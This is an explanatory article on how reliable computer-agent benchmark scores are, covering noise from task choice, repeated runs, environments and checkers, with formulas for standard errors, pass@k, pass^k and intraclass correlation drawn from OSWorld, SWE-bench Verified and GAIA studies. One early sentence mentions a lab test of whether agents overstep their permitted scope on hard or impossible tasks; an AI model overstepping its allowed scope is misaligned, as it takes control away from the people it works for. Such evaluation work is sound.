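# How reliable are computer-agent benchmarks of a few hundred tasks?

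## What an executable agent benchmark measures and where error enters

A computer agent is an AI model that reads a computer's screen or the output of commands, then clicks, types and edits files to carry out an instruction. An executable agent benchmark tests these agents on a live desktop, browser or terminal, and a program, or sometimes another model, checks whether each attempt succeeded. The score is usually the percentage of tasks passed. Most of these benchmarks have about 90 to 800 tasks, and their scores can change by several points for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.

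The research institute Epoch AI notes that researchers, decision makers and the public use benchmark results to judge what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Laboratories also base safety judgements on tests. Anthropic's report on its Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has a section of evaluations for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model and supported this with a test of whether agents overstep their permitted scope when tasks are hard or impossible.

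### One task from start to verdict

A task consists of an instruction, a computer's starting state and a rule for deciding success. For example, one task in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong first released in April 2024, has the instruction "Copy the screenshot 1.png from the desktop to where my cursor is located".

Before the agent starts, the test software restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) to a saved state, so that no trace of an earlier attempt remains. A script then sets up the task. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes one that opens a document in the word processor LibreOffice Writer and presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line.

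The agent, which consists of a model and the software around it (the harness), now receives the instruction and, typically, a screenshot. The model responds with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a string of keystrokes. The harness carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot. This loop ends when the model declares the task finished or impossible, or when it runs out of steps. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to say so. The step limit affects scores considerably. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

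After the agent finishes, the harness described in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* does some post-processing, retrieves the relevant files or settings, and runs an evaluation function on them. This function, called a checker, is a program that inspects the result and returns pass or fail. OSWorld has 134 checkers. For a text document, a checker can compare the saved file with a correct copy prepared by the benchmark's builders. The score depends on the end state rather than on the agent's steps, but anyone who wants to know why an attempt failed can read the trajectory, which is the full record of observations, actions and model text.

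A run is one attempt at one task, and a full run is one attempt at every task. Each task counts for 0.28 of a percentage point in a full run of 361 tasks, and almost one percentage point in a full run of 108.

### The main suites and their scores

A benchmark's suite is its whole fixed list of tasks. The suites below differ in where the agent acts and how its work is graded. Some use a container, a sealed-off software environment that uses fewer resources than a virtual machine.

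| Suite | Tasks | Environment | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 (361 without the Google Drive tasks) | Linux desktop in a virtual machine, with some live websites | Programs check final files and application state |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | Desktop in a virtual machine, with 31 self-hosted websites | About 27 weighted checkpoints per task, mostly checked by program |
| WebArena | 812 | Browser with self-hosted websites | Programs check the answer's text, the web address and the page's state |
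| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Container with a code repository | Software tests run on the agent's code |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | Container with a command line | Tests run on the final state of the container |
| AndroidWorld | 116 | Emulated Android phone | Programs check device and app state |
| GAIA, validation set | about 165 | Open web and supplied files | Short answer compared with a reference answer |

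Eight OSWorld-Verified tasks need Google Drive, where logins can fail when the machine's network address changes. XLANG Lab lets testers leave these tasks out if they report doing so, which is why the benchmark has two sizes. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so many are variations on one another.

The highest official score on OSWorld-Verified is 90.2%, reached in July 2026 by the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a Chinese system that adds a framework to a model. The best general-purpose model without an added framework is Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%. Both figures come from Yutori's copy of the August 7 results. In 2024 the best model passed 12.24% of tasks, and people passed about 72%. Results on coding suites are at least as close to the maximum scores. R&D World (2026), which collected figures from laboratories' own documents in June, listed Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

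OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task, according to Epoch AI. Each agent gets two scores. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints it passes. When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks. By early December, the top entry on *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, was Claude Opus 5, which completed 44.33% of the tasks and had a partial score of 77.67%. The page did not list Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, so 44.33% may well understate what agents can now do.

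The 44.33% cannot be the result of one full run, since 44.33% of 108 tasks is 47.9 tasks. Either some tasks dropped out (43 passes out of 97 would fit) or the figure averages several runs. The same page also lists Claude Opus 5 at 31.43%, with the same effort setting and style of tool use, and gives no reason for the 13-point gap. A likely cause is a change in the benchmark. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, warns that the releases of June 24 and August 8 differ in tasks and grading. It also notes that Anthropic's own figure for Claude Fable 5.1, 41.7% complete, comes from a run with modified tasks and grading. So "the score on OSWorld 2.0" can still refer to results from different tasks and grading.

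### Why the suites are small

An agent task is harder to build than a written test question because it needs a working machine in a known state, the right files and accounts, and a checker that accepts every correct result and rejects wrong ones. The checker is often the hard part. One OSWorld task is to join two spreadsheet files, with no instruction about the header rows, so the checker has to accept every sensible way of handling them. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld, and outside institutions still found about 300 problems. A team of about ten people took roughly two months to fix them. A suite ten times the size would need the same care for each additional task.

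Running the tasks also takes time and money. A full run of OSWorld once took more than ten hours, but renting up to 50 cloud machines at a time cut that to minutes. OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes for each, according to an OpenAI figure reported by Steel.dev, so running all 108 one after another would take about three days. Model usage for a full run of OSWorld 2.0 cost about $259 with MiniMax M3 and about $3,870 with Claude Opus 4.7, so five full runs with Opus would cost about $19,000.

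Most developers therefore run a suite once. In the official OSWorld-Verified results, the great majority of entries rest on a single run. The standard deviation, which measures how much results vary between runs, is listed as 0.0 for these entries because one run gives no variation to measure, but readers can easily mistake this for perfect consistency.

### Reliability and validity

A benchmark is reliable if it would give the same score again, and valid if that score measures the ability people take it to measure. It can be one without being the other. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited recorded failures and found an OSWorld task about the computer's battery percentage that no agent could complete, because the folder where Linux keeps battery information was empty on the virtual machine. Every attempt at such a task fails, so the result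 is highly repeatable but useless as evidence about the agent.

Validity also depends on how far one generalizes from the tasks. In its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI concluded that a near-perfect score would mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks in Linux with popular open-source programs, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet. That is a real ability, but well short of doing an office job. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the longer tasks in *OSWorld2.0* because they judged that existing benchmarks missed the complexity of real computer work. The scores support that judgment. Claude Opus 5 passes 83.4% of OSWorld-Verified but completes less than half of OSWorld 2.0, although people describe both as tests of "computer use".

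Scores also depend on what counts as success. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, objects that checking the final state hides how and why an agent failed. That benchmark divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and has language models judge each subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on it. The two tests define success differently, so the lower score does not show that the 83.4% was an error, and neither score can substitute for the other.

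### Four sources of error

Even when the ability being measured is defined, for instance as the share of everyday desktop tasks an agent can complete, a score can differ from the true value in four ways.

Error first enters through the choice of tasks, because a suite contains only a small selection of the tasks its builders might have written. Another team following the same plan would have picked different documents, websites and menu options, some of which would suit a given agent better. The resulting variation in scores is called task-sampling noise.

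The score also depends on the particular run. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, and one different click early on can lead to a different screen and then a different result. An agent that passes a task today may fail it tomorrow with nothing changed. This variation is called run noise, and its size cannot be estimated from a single full run.

The environment can malfunction even when the agent makes no mistakes. In the cursor task above, Writer must load the document before the set-up script presses any keys. If Writer opens too slowly, the keystrokes don't reach the document and the agent starts from the wrong state. LibreOffice took a minute to open on some freshly started cloud machines until XLANG Lab reworked the machine images. Live websites can also disrupt tasks by blocking automated visitors, requiring visitors to prove they are human, or changing their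 content. For example, speedtest.net removed the export button that one OSWorld task relied on. By Epoch AI's count, about 10% of OSWorld's tasks use live data.

Last, the grading may be wrong. One OSWorld task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The result is correct whether or not the empty line between them is double-spaced, but the original checker did not accept both versions. Dong and colleagues judged that 15.3% of the 150 recorded failures in their audit should not have counted as failures, either because the agent had succeeded or because the task could not be completed. Checkers also sometimes pass work that only looks right.

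On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that the choice of harness had the biggest effect on performance. This effect counts as error when a reader credits the whole score to the model, but not when the reader wants to know how good a particular agent is, because the harness is part of the agent.

The four sources of error also need different remedies. More tasks reduce task-sampling noise and more runs reduce run noise, because chance errors tend to cancel out over many tasks or runs. Repeating runs does not fix a checker that rejects a correct answer, because it will reject that answer every time. Some environment failures are occasional, such as those caused by a slow-loading program, while others, such as a deleted button, affect every later run.

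### Standard error and the 95% interval

Statistics has a standard way of expressing the part that is due to chance, and a coin is enough to explain it. Toss a fair coin 100 times. The expected number of heads is 50, but nobody would be surprised by 46 or 55. If a thousand people each made 100 tosses, their counts would scatter around 50, and the standard error describes the typical size of that scatter. For outcomes that are either yes or no it is

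standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the true share of heads and n the number of tosses. Here that is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95% of the thousand people would land within two standard errors of the truth (1.96, to be more exact), which means between 40 and 60 heads.

When a coin's bias is unknown, we work backwards from the tosses to estimate it. Someone who gets 60 heads in 100 tosses puts 0.6 into the formula and finds a standard error of 4.9 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 60% gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. The 95% means that about 95 in 100 intervals made this way would contain the true share of heads. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tosses, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses.

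Each benchmark task is like a coin toss, with a pass counting as heads. Epoch AI reports an example of about the right size, though it comes from a written test, the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Changing the prompt and the randomness setting moved one model's average between 74% and 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them. By the formula, a score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3 points, which is large enough to account for that spread.

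Some publishers of agent scores report such margins. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), which reports on a coding benchmark, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 65.5% ± 6.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 45.3% ± 6.3. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The next three models scored 41.5%, 41.3% and 40.8%, each with a margin of more than 6 points, so their order is little evidence of which is better.

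An interval of this kind is calculated as if every verdict were correct. If a checker wrongly fails the same ten of 361 tasks for every agent able to do them, each of those agents scores 2.8 points too low, and its interval is centred too low without being noticeably wider.

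## Why the same agent gets different results on repeated runs

Run noise begins with how a language model produces text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one and adds it to the text. The model then computes the next probabilities from the whole text, including the new token.

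A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. Above zero, it picks at random, choosing more probable tokens more often, so two runs of the same task can differ from the first token. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, but runs still differ because the probabilities vary slightly from one computation to the next.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A large model needs billions of additions for each token, spread over many processors. Servers also process several requests together in a batch, and the batch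 size can change the order of the additions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) lists rounding, parallel computation, hardware and batching among the known reasons why temperature 0 does not give identical output. The errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but a long run has many points where this can happen.

Timing in the environment also makes runs differ. A harness may take a screenshot just before a window opens in one run and just after in the next. The model then receives a different image, so its probabilities change even if its arithmetic is exact. Crashes and memory shortages can also change a result, but those are failures of the test equipment and need to be handled separately.

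### From one token to opposite outcomes

One different token in a short answer would often be harmless, but an agent acts on what it writes, so a change in wording can change the command it runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case in SWE-bench Verified. The task was to change Django, a web framework, so that programs could loop directly over its Paginator, the component that splits long lists into pages. The model Qwen3-32B attempted the task twice at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens were the same. At token 94, the first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched inside one file, whose location the model had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. Both found the right code, but the first run inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's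 syntax, and the task failed. The second run inserted it in the right place and passed.

The example shows that two runs with the same settings can diverge early, with one passing and the other failing. It does not prove that token 94 caused the failure. The first run had already found the correct file when it went wrong, and later differences between the runs may have mattered more than the first one.

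Two runs of the same agent normally diverge early, even at temperature 0. With DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0.

### Ten full runs of each agent

To measure how much such differences change the overall score, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models whose weights are public. They ran each model in two harnesses: nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote themselves, and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. In each harness, they used two temperatures, 0 and the one recommended for the model. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total.

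| Model | Temperature | nano-agent: mean score ± standard deviation | R2E-Gym: mean score ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

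Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten full runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That gap tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is the better measure. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer who published only the best of ten full runs could expect to score about 2.3 points above the average without improving the agent.

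Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the table's six comparisons and rose in the other four. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 in one harness and 15 points lower in the other. Setting the temperature to 0 for repeatability may therefore weaken the agent without reducing the noise.

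These standard deviations are smaller than the coin-toss formula would suggest. For a score of 34.4% on 500 tasks it gives 2.1 points, against a measured 1.5. The reason is that tasks are not equally uncertain. If p is the agent's chance of passing a particular task, and N is the number of tasks, then

standard deviation of one full run = √(sum of p × (1 − p) over all tasks) / N.

A task that the agent passes half the time adds 0.25 to the run-to-run variance in the number of tasks passed, and one that it passes 90% of the time adds 0.09. Tasks that it always passes or always fails add nothing. The share of variation that lies between tasks, called the intraclass correlation, therefore determines how much a tester gains from repeating the tasks.

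### How many runs a small improvement needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. If both versions complete n full runs, the number required is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / true improvement)²,

rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of the cases in which the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that really exists. Bjarnason and colleagues applied the formula to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they had measured.

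| True improvement | Runs per agent, standard deviation 0.7 | Runs per agent, standard deviation 1.5 | Runs per agent, standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs of each agent. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Developers often announce gains of 2 or 3 points based on a single run, which is too little evidence. One run of each agent is usually enough to detect a 10-point gain.

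The formula requires a known standard deviation. Two runs are too few to estimate it well, so a tester who makes only two has to use the standard deviation from a similar agent.

A more serious limit is that these numbers apply only to a fixed list of tasks. The standard deviation in the formula measures only run noise, and extra runs don't reduce task-sampling noise. Nine runs can therefore show that one agent is better on SWE-bench Verified without showing that it is better at fixing software in general.

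Scores also vary more between runs on smaller suites. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified would become 3.2 points on a 108-task suite if its tasks were equally unsteady, and detecting a 2-point improvement would take 41 full runs per agent instead of 9. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and 41 full runs with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost nearly $160,000. The other agent in the comparison would also need 41 runs.

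### Passing at least once and passing every time

Repeated runs also allow two measures that a single run cannot provide. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has attempted a task m times and succeeded c times, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

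where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Each formula considers every possible group of k attempts out of the m on record. The first finds the share of groups with at least one success, and the second finds the share with nothing but successes. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 7 of 10 runs, and let k be 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Only one of these groups contains no successes, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 99.2%. All three runs succeed in C(7, 3) = 35 groups, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate of 70%. With k = 10, pass@k is 100%, while pass^k is 0% because some of the runs failed. Readers therefore need to know k to interpret either measure.

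On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had an average pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (success in all five) of 15.5%. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

The gap can be wider on a desktop. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent ten times on each OSWorld task. The agent used the model GPT-5 and a harness called Agent S3. It passed about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times, so on about 42% of the tasks it passed some runs and failed others.

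Even so, the 36% consists largely of tasks that the agent handles dependably. Its average pass rate over three runs was 57.6%, and if it had had that same chance on every task, it would have passed only about 0.4% of them ten times in a row.

### What makes desktop agents steadier

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then tried to remove the causes of inconsistency one by one. They began with randomness inside the model. They ran three smaller models with public weights at temperature 0, using a method of computation whose results don't depend on batch size. If randomness in the model were the only cause, an agent would now pass a task either every time or never, and its average pass rate would equal its pass^3.

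Results still varied between runs. OpenCUA's pass^3, the share of tasks it passed in all three runs, rose from 12.5% to 18.0%, and UI-TARS-1.5's rose from 15.2% to 20.5%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. All three models still had an average pass rate higher than their pass^3, and OpenCUA's average was 25.9%. A model that computes the same output from the same input can vary only if the input varies, so the most likely source of the remaining differences is the desktop, for example screenshots that captured a program at different moments.

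Reusing the same written plan in every run helped little beyond the effect of deterministic computation. With both, Qwen3-VL-8B did no better than with ordinary random sampling, and the other two models improved modestly.

Clearer instructions did more to make results consistent. Many OSWorld tasks can reasonably be read in several ways, and an agent may choose a different one each time. One instruction is to make Times New Roman the default font, which could apply to the open document or to every future document. Another asks for a "note" on a slide. The agent added a comment, but the checker looked for speaker notes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions to state what the checkers required, then corrected 25 of the 361 by hand because the rewriting had made those tasks impossible or trivial. They also tested letting the agent retry a failed task up to five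 times, either told only that it had failed or given feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong.

| OSWorld tasks passed in all three runs | GPT-5 with Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions, no retries | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback on the error | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

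Clearer instructions raised the number of tasks that the GPT-5 agent passed in all three runs by a net 48. McNemar's test, which compares two settings task by task, rules out chance as a plausible explanation. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt at a clear task was slightly more dependable than up to six attempts at an unclear one, while Kimi gained more from retries.

The improvement partly reflects how the runs were graded. The new wording came from the checkers' criteria, so it specified which of several reasonable results would count. Some of the original "failures" were good work under another reading of the task. The experiment therefore shows that unclear tasks produce inconsistent grades, but it cannot distinguish an agent that performs inconsistently from one that does acceptable work in different ways.

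### Steady averages can hide unsteady tasks

An agent's overall score can stay the same between runs even when its results on individual tasks change, because new passes and new failures can cancel out. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on short browser tasks such as moving a slider or filtering a table. They ran 278 of the tasks twice with four models, each operating the browser in two ways. No overall score moved by more than 1.4 points between the two runs. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, scored 52.5% both times, even though its result changed on 48 tasks (17.3%), half from fail to pass and half from pass to fail.

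The perfect tie was partly luck. If 48 results flip and each is equally likely to go either way, the totals will typically differ by about 7 tasks, or 2.5 points. The flips also matter to anyone who uses a list of failures to learn what an agent cannot do. GPT-5 mini failed 132 tasks in its first run but passed 24 of them in the second.

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a benchmark for coding assistants. It has 16 scenarios, each played with two simulated users of different temperament, for a total of 32 cases. They ran the model GLM-5.1 through the benchmark five times. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of just 0.94 on a scale of 100. But on the pass-or-fail checks, only 15 cases passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

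The index was steady partly because pass-or-fail checks make up only one sixth of it, and ratings by a language model make up the rest. The counts for the individual cases imply that the pass rate alone would have a standard deviation of about 6 points from run to run, so 0.94 greatly understates the noise in the pass rate.

Agents differ in how consistent they are. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt each of 50 tasks five times. The tasks came from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments whose graders rate each result as pass, partial or fail. A model's five attempts at a task received different ratings on 18% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% for Claude Opus 5, 24% for Muse Spark 1.2, 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Grading did not cause these differences, since the graders gave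 identical ratings when the researchers ran them five times on the same saved work.

The figure for Sonnet is uncertain, because a separate set of five runs on 87 tasks gave 25.3%. The 50 tasks were chosen at random from those 87, so about 13 of them should have varied, but 23 did. Five runs are also too few to measure reliably how much results vary on a single task. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time, making the task look perfectly stable.

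In the 87-task set, Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. A single run cannot distinguish tasks an agent always passes from those it passes only sometimes. It also tends to overstate the agent's performance on unstable tasks recorded as passes, because they are counted as passes only if that run went well. On repeat runs, the average score on these tasks fell for all five models. Recorded failures scored higher on average when repeated, and across all tasks the average score changed by 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

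Stronger models also get different results on repeated runs. Sediqin and colleagues also examined five public runs of each of five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a 66-task version of the command-line benchmark. Depending on the agent, between 27.3% and 42.4% of the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its first run but failed 21 of them in at least one other run.

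Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports a larger drop on ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday office tasks that the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 75% in one test, which dropped to 49% when the testers repeated it two more times. Chance is unlikely to explain a 26-point drop between full runs. On 100 tasks, run noise gives a score a standard deviation of at most 5 points, and the difference between two scores a standard deviation of at most about 7. The figures would make more sense if the agent passed 75% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 49% all three times. Its reported average of 62.5% would fit that reading, but Rubio-Licht does not define the two figures.

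### Noise in a score and a trait of the agent

Two agents can both average 50% on the same 100 tasks but differ in how much their scores vary between runs. If the first always passes the same 50 tasks and fails the rest, its score is 50% on every run. If the second has an even chance of passing each task, its score has a standard deviation of 5 points. Over five runs, the first agent passes 50% of the tasks every time, while the second passes about 3% every time and about 97% at least once.

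For ranking agents by average pass rate, the second agent's variation between runs is noise, and averaging over more runs reduces its effect. But users will still encounter the inconsistency, and pass^k is a way to measure it. More runs make that measurement more precise, but they don't make the agent more dependable.

How much consistency matters depends on the work. A programmer with good software tests can run an agent three times and keep a version that passes, so pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is a fair guide to the agent's usefulness. On the 106 long business-software tasks in *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best of three attempts scored roughly 8 points higher than a single attempt for four models, counting partial credit. A second attempt is less useful when an agent is asked to pay an invoice, because a wrong payment may be hard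 to reverse, so the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

Even pass^k can overstate how consistent an agent will be for its users, because a benchmark resets the machine to the same state before every run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this by changing the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and dock position (the dock is the bar of program icons) between runs. None of the changes affected how the programs worked. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a drop that chance would not readily explain. The GPT-5 agent fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5 stayed at about 36%.

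## How precisely a few hundred tasks measure one agent

Repeated runs measure how often an agent passes a benchmark's particular tasks, but most readers of a benchmark score want to know how often the agent would succeed at tasks of that kind in general. The precision of that estimate usually depends much more on the number of tasks than on the number of runs, though both matter.

### The variance of an average score

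Let p be the agent's average pass rate over all the tasks that the builders might have written, and p_i its pass rate on task i. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the result of any run is

result = p + (p_i − p) + (result − p_i).

The term (p_i − p) is how much easier or harder the task is for this agent than the average task. The term (result − p_i) is the luck of that run. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much each term varies. The between-task variance, B, is the variance of p_i across tasks. The within-task variance, W, is the average of p_i × (1 − p_i) across tasks, and it measures run noise.

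Now average the results of n tasks with T runs each. Luck is new in every run, so it averages out over all n × T runs. A task's difficulty is the same in all its runs, so it averages out only over the n tasks. This gives

variance of the score = B/n + W/(nT),

and the standard error is the square root. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived this split for tests of language models. The derivation treats the tasks as random draws from an unlimited, imaginary collection. No team builds a suite that way, so the formula covers the luck of the draw but not a systematic lean, for example towards tasks that are easy to grade.

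The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-task share of the total:

ICC = B / (B + W).

For pass-or-fail results, B + W equals p × (1 − p), so the score and the ICC together determine both parts.

If an agent passes 80% of the tasks in a suite of 369, the size of OSWorld, and the ICC is 0.7, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, of which B is 0.112 and W is 0.048. With one run, the standard error is √(0.16/369), or 2.1 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 4.1 points.

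| Test design, 80% success, ICC 0.7 | 95% margin, 369 tasks | 95% margin, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each task | ±4.1 points | ±7.8 points |
| Five runs of each task | ±3.6 | ±6.8 |
| Unlimited runs of each task | ±3.4 | ±6.6 |
| Five runs, wrongly treated as independent | ±1.8 | ±3.5 |

Running each task five times instead of once narrows the margin by only half a point, and no number of runs of the same 369 tasks gets it below ±3.4. The last row shows the common mistake of counting five runs of 369 tasks as 1,845 different tasks. Putting n = 1,845 into the coin-toss formula gives ±1.8, which is too narrow. A margin of ±2 points would take about 1,540 tasks run once each, or about 1,080 tasks run an unlimited number of times.

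With one run of each task (T = 1), the coin-toss formula is correct and the margin doesn't depend on the ICC, because both parts of the variance shrink only with n. The ICC matters when there are more runs. In the example, five runs of each task would reduce the margin to ±2.7 if the ICC were 0.3, but would leave it at ±4.0 if the ICC were 0.93.

### What the ICC is for real agents

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured the ICC on questions that agents answer by reasoning and searching the web. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions, which have three levels of difficulty. Another model, o4-mini, graded the answers against the reference answers, and runs longer than 120 seconds counted as failures. The within-task variances in the table were calculated from the published between-task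 variances and ICCs.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o: score, ICC, within-task variance | GPT-5: score, ICC, within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7%, 0.56, 0.078 | 62.3%, 0.77, 0.054 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2%, 0.66, 0.061 | 54.2%, 0.75, 0.064 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6%, 0.30, 0.043 | 44.2%, 0.63, 0.094 |

They also tested eight model set-ups on 50 questions drawn at random from FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that require combining information from several documents. The ICCs ranged from 0.50 for GPT-5 with search to 0.74 for GPT-4o with search.

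The ICC is the right quantity for planning a test, but it is a poor measure of how dependable an agent is. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting it as a measure of consistency, and they interpret GPT-5's higher ICC on level 3 as a sign that it is the steadier agent. But GPT-5's results on a given level 3 question varied more than twice as much as GPT-4o's. Its ICC is higher because its variance between questions exceeded GPT-4o's by an even larger factor. GPT-4o failed nearly everything on that level, so its results varied little either within or between questions.

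The estimated ICC fell as the number of runs rose. It stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 on level 3, where GPT-4o's estimate went from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Much of that fall comes from the formula. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate B as the variance of the tasks' observed averages, but these averages still contain run noise, which adds W/T to the estimate. For GPT-4o on level 2 with two runs, this error alone would raise the ICC from 0.66 to 0.71, close to the published estimate of 0.706. A tester who subtracts W/T from B removes the error and may need far fewer than 32 runs, although the estimate will still be rough if there are few tasks.

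Two runs are enough for a first estimate, with W equal to half the share of tasks on which they disagree. Guan and colleagues ran 278 short browser tasks twice. They report that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the Browser-Use harness scored 87.1% on average and that its two runs disagreed on 5.8% of the tasks. So W is 0.029, the total is 0.112 and the ICC is about 0.74. The variance formula then gives a 95% interval of 83.4% to 90.8%. Guan and colleagues got almost the same interval, 83.3% to 90.6%, by bootstrapping, which means drawing 278 tasks at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, recalculating the score, and doing this 10,000 times. The other three models they tested with that harness have ICCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

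Tests of coding agents can give similar ICCs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests small coding agents, reports eight runs of a baseline agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. Variation within tasks made up 34% of the total variation, so the ICC is about 0.66.

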